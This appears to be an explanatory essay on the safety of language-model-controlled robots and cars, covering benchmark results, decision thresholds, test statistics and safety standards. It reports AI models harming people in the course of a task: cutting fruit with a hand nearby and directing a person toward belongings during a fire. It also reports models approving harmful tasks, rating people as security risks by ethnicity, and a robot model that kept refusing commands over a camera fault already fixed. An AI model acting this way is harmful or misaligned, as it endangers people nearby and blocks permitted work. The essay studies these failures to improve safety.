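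Some of the gap between recognising hazards and planning safely arises because the chance of missing at least one hazard grows with the number of hazards. A model that spots 91.8% of hazards, with independent errors, would spot all 12 only 36% of the time. That can't explain the results for Gemini 3 Pro, which would spot all 12 about 91% of the time at its measured rate. Its plans were free of hazards in only 37% of tasks without the safety help and 85% with it. The last step of that help, in which the model reviews its own plans, could make results worse. When GPT-5 mini did this, the share of tasks it completed fell from 79.8% to 60.9%, and the share it completed safely fell from 53.1% to 48.2%.

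Violations in this test include hazards that may not injure anyone, such as an open cupboard. Of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe tasks with self-review, 62% were unsafe only because of what it left behind, such as an open fridge or a burner still on. The simulator gave the models a complete and correct description of the home, which a real robot wouldn't have.

*ResponsibleRobotBench* (2025), a benchmark for robots that handle objects, shows a more direct failure. In one task, the robot had to cut fruit with a person's hand nearby. In all 100 episodes, GPT-4o mini and a Qwen model identified the danger to the person but cut anyway, without asking for the hand to be moved. In another task, lighting a candle with nothing flammable nearby, GPT-4o wrongly predicted a fire hazard in 88 of 100 episodes but completed all 100 safely. A test that only asked the models to name hazards would have scored the unsafe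 fruit-cutting episodes above the safe candle-lighting ones.

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind safety benchmark built from American hospital injury reports. Given written descriptions, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 picked the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. When the danger appeared in a generated video, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude.

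In another part of the benchmark, the models saw a generated image and a rule about the robot's limits, such as a maximum load of 20 kg, and had to point to objects the robot could safely handle. Depending on the model, they pointed to a forbidden object in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Jindal and colleagues kept only images that contained a forbidden object, so the rates would be lower in ordinary scenes. Extra training that included 200 labelled examples gave one of Google's robotics models the lowest violation rate of all, which suggests that much of the problem can be fixed. Newer models have since replaced those in the comparison.

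Azeem and colleagues tested whether language models would approve 31 harmful tasks, including taking away someone's mobility aid. They counted a model as unsafe if it rated even one harmful task acceptable, one harmful task feasible, or one impossible task feasible. Every model did all three. The models are now old and worked only from text. Because a single bad rating was enough to fail, the results show that these failures can happen but don't measure how often.

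Removing the language model doesn't necessarily make a robot more careful. In the simulated apartment that Sobczak and colleagues used, two rule-based planners that matched the words of an instruction to objects on the map didn't ask for clarification on any of the 41 ambiguous instructions. The simplest language-model planner correctly asked on 32 of them.

### How one wrong choice spreads through a plan

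One CAPSafe task is to heat a slice of potato on a plate in the microwave. The first plate is dirty and has a metal knife on it. Another plate is metal, and the microwave has a metal spoon inside.

Suppose the model detects the dirt and switches to the metal plate, but doesn't account for the metal. It then puts the potato on the plate, opens the microwave, takes out the spoon, puts the plate inside, closes the door and starts the heating, which creates a more serious hazard than the dirt. Every step after the first would be sensible if the plate were microwave-safe, so a validator without a rule about metal would approve them all.

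Mistakes can also become harder to undo. If the robot cuts the potato with the dirty knife, washing the knife afterwards leaves the slice contaminated, so the robot has to throw the slice away, wash the knife and cut another. Farag and colleagues found that, across all nine models with self-review, 57% of the hazards encountered remained unaddressed. The models took a corrective action, such as washing the plate, for 32% and chose a safer object for 11%.

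Errors also compound over long plans, as they did with SayCan's skills. CAPSafe tasks need about 22 steps on average, so for a whole plan to be safe 99.9% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 22,000 attempts.

### Why the more accurate model can be the more dangerous one

A car deciding whether to move into a lane will cause a collision if it moves when the lane is occupied, and will waste a little time if it brakes when the lane is clear. The car should choose the action with the lower expected loss, as in Kiyani and colleagues' method for accepting or rejecting answers.

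If a collision is 1,000 times as bad as needless braking, proceeding is better than braking only when the probability that the lane is clear exceeds 1,000/1,001, or about 0.999. Even at 95%, the expected loss is 50 for proceeding and 0.95 for braking, counting needless braking as 1.

Suppose braking itself causes an equally serious rear-end collision one time in 500. This adds 2 to the expected loss from braking and lowers the threshold to about 0.997. A rule that treats stopping as harmless would make the car brake too often.

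The threshold is difficult to reach with a language model alone. Suppose the lane is clear 80% of the time, or odds of 4 to 1, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time whether or not the lane is clear. The answer "clear" multiplies the odds by nine, to 36 to 1, or a probability of 97%. Reaching the required 1,000 to 1 would take three independent answers of this quality. Three replies from the same model are not independent, so the car needs evidence from its sensors.

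Weighting some errors more heavily than others can reverse a ranking by accuracy. The single-action test in CAPSafe contained 500 safe and 500 unsafe actions. The table below weights the measured error rates by an invented ratio, treating a missed hazard as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Model | Accuracy | Missed hazards | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 92.6% | 41 | 33 | 41,033 |
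| GPT-5 mini | 90.7% | 13 | 80 | 13,080 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88.2% | 4 | 114 | 4,114 |

The most accurate of the three models is by far the most expensive. In this test, Gemini 3 Pro is a better choice than Qwen3-32B if a missed hazard costs at least about 2.2 times as much as a false alarm.

Whether Gemini is the better choice also depends on how common hazards are. Half the actions in the test were unsafe, which is unlikely in a home. If only 1% were unsafe, Gemini's many false alarms would matter more, and a missed hazard would have to be about 215 times as bad as a false alarm for Gemini to be the better choice. That may be true of a fire but not of a dirty plate, so a robot might reasonably use different thresholds for each.

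Average accuracy can also hide which people the errors affect. Azeem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, to judge people's security risk for a patrol robot. It gave "high risk" a probability close to zero for almost every description, but about 50% for someone described as Iraqi. Its average accuracy would still be very high in a building with few Iraqi visitors.

### When a correct answer expires

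A clear lane can fill up while a model is still writing its answer. If vehicles enter the lane at random, the chance that it is still clear is:

probability clear now = probability clear when observed × e^(−rate of arrival × delay)

Suppose there was a 0.9995 probability that the lane was clear when the camera recorded it, and a vehicle enters the lane every 100 seconds on average.

| Delay | Probability that the lane is still clear |
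|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 99.95% |
| 0.05 seconds | 99.90% |
| 1 second | 99.0% |
| 5 seconds | 95.1% |

With a threshold of 0.999, the answer is usable for only a twentieth of a second. Better reasoning would hardly help, because even a perfect answer would expire after a tenth of a second. The car therefore has to check the lane again with fast sensors just before it moves. If a family moves its toaster once a year, a model's answer about where the toaster is will be almost as reliable ten seconds later. This supports Waymo's choice to use the slow model to interpret a scene and faster software for immediate control.

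Household robots face the same problem near people. Jindal and colleagues asked models for the last moment at which a humanoid robot could have prevented an injury in a video. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error was up to 0.75 seconds. In that time, an arm moving at one metre per second travels 75 cm. Intervening late is worse than intervening early, because the robot fails to prevent the injury, while an early intervention may only be annoying.

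Using a smaller, faster model can reduce errors caused by delay but produce more wrong answers. GPT-5 mini was 20 percentage points less accurate than GPT-5 at identifying the most likely injury from text. In *HomeSafe-Bench*, Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) also identify slow perception as a cause of dangerous errors in the home. They built 438 test cases from simulation and generated video to measure how well models detect unsafe actions as they happen.

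Old information can also make a robot refuse a safe command. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) used text prompts and artificial sensor readings to test models that direct a humanoid robot. After the prompts reported a disconnected camera, GPT-4o mini kept refusing commands for that reason even though the camera was working again. A time limit on each stored fact would be a simple remedy, provided the robot checked the fact again when the limit expired.

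### How many successes it takes to rule out a rare failure

Suppose a system completes a number of independent trials without failing. The highest failure rate that is still consistent with this result, at 95% confidence, is the rate at which such a run of successes would happen only 5% of the time:

highest plausible failure rate = 1 − 0.05^(1 ÷ number of trials)

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
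|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |

For more than about 20 trials, dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same result. Showing that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 trials therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, about 4,700 trials are needed.

The first row applies directly to an agreement score. A model that gives the same answer five times could still give a different one up to 45% of the time, whether or not the repeated answer is correct.

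The calculation also applies to safety tests. In the humanoid study, Gemini 2.5 Flash had no safety violations in five runs, while GPT-4o mini had 19 and a small Qwen model had 156. Gemini clearly did better, but five clean runs are consistent with a violation in up to 45% of runs.

Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, gave models two versions of a written fire scenario and asked which way to go, 100 times per version. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit every time in the easy version. In the harder version, which mentioned important thesis materials elsewhere in the building, it chose the exit 67 times, directed the person to those materials 32 times, and directed them to a server room once. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit every time in both versions.

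A designer who had tested only the easy version would have calculated a failure rate of at most 3%, but a small change to the scene raised the rate to 33%. Repeating one question measures how much the answers vary, but it doesn't sample the situations a robot will meet. The 3,000 trials therefore have to come from the conditions of actual use, including enough of the rare and dangerous ones. Because the older model did better, designers should also repeat safety tests after an upgrade.

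Even a large fleet can't rule out very rare events quickly. Showing that a particular kind of crash happens less than once in 100 million miles takes 300 million miles without one. Waymo has driven over 200 million miles, but it keeps retraining its software, and whether miles driven by an earlier version still count depends on what has changed.

### What safety standards require when the failure rate is unknown

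Traditional safety standards allow very few dangerous failures. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels. The second requires a safety function that works continuously to average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Showing this by testing alone would take three million hours without a failure, or about 340 years for one robot running nonstop. Jindal and colleagues name this standard and ISO 13849-1, a similar one for machinery, as goals that models could meet only after closing the gaps in their benchmark results.

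Those hourly limits suit parts that fail at random, such as relays, but a language model can fail every time a certain situation arises, even when nothing is broken. Azeem and colleagues cite the safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf, who criticises applying methods for random hardware failures to complex AI systems. She recommends assessing the whole system within a defined set of operating conditions.

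ISO 21448, published in 2022, takes this kind of approach for road vehicles. It covers harm from systems that work as built but have inadequate abilities or specifications, such as a car that misreads an officer's signal even though no part has failed. The manufacturer must identify conditions that could trigger such errors, reduce the known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones and show that the remaining risk meets a stated criterion. It must also watch for new problems after release.

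ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, gives guidance for AI in road vehicles. Manufacturers derive requirements for the AI component from the safety of the whole vehicle, then support a safety argument with evidence about the training data, the tests and the performance in use. The document does not give a failure rate that a manufacturer can assume for an untested language model, so the manufacturer has to run further tests, narrow the operating conditions or add protection elsewhere in the vehicle.

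ISO 10218-1, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots, and Jindal and colleagues drew on it for their benchmark's rules. A designer who can't establish how often a language model fails can keep it out of the safety function. The model may then choose which object to fetch, while a separate controller with a known failure rate limits the robot arm's speed and force.

A separate safety check can also make testing more practical. Suppose an accident happens only if a model gives a dangerous answer and an independent check fails to stop it. If each fails less than 3.2% of the time, both fail together less than once in 1,000 cases. Supporting those limits would take about 95 failure-free trials of each, compared with 3,000 trials of the complete system. The smaller number of trials is not enough if the check shares the model's mistakes, and testing the two separately would not reveal this.
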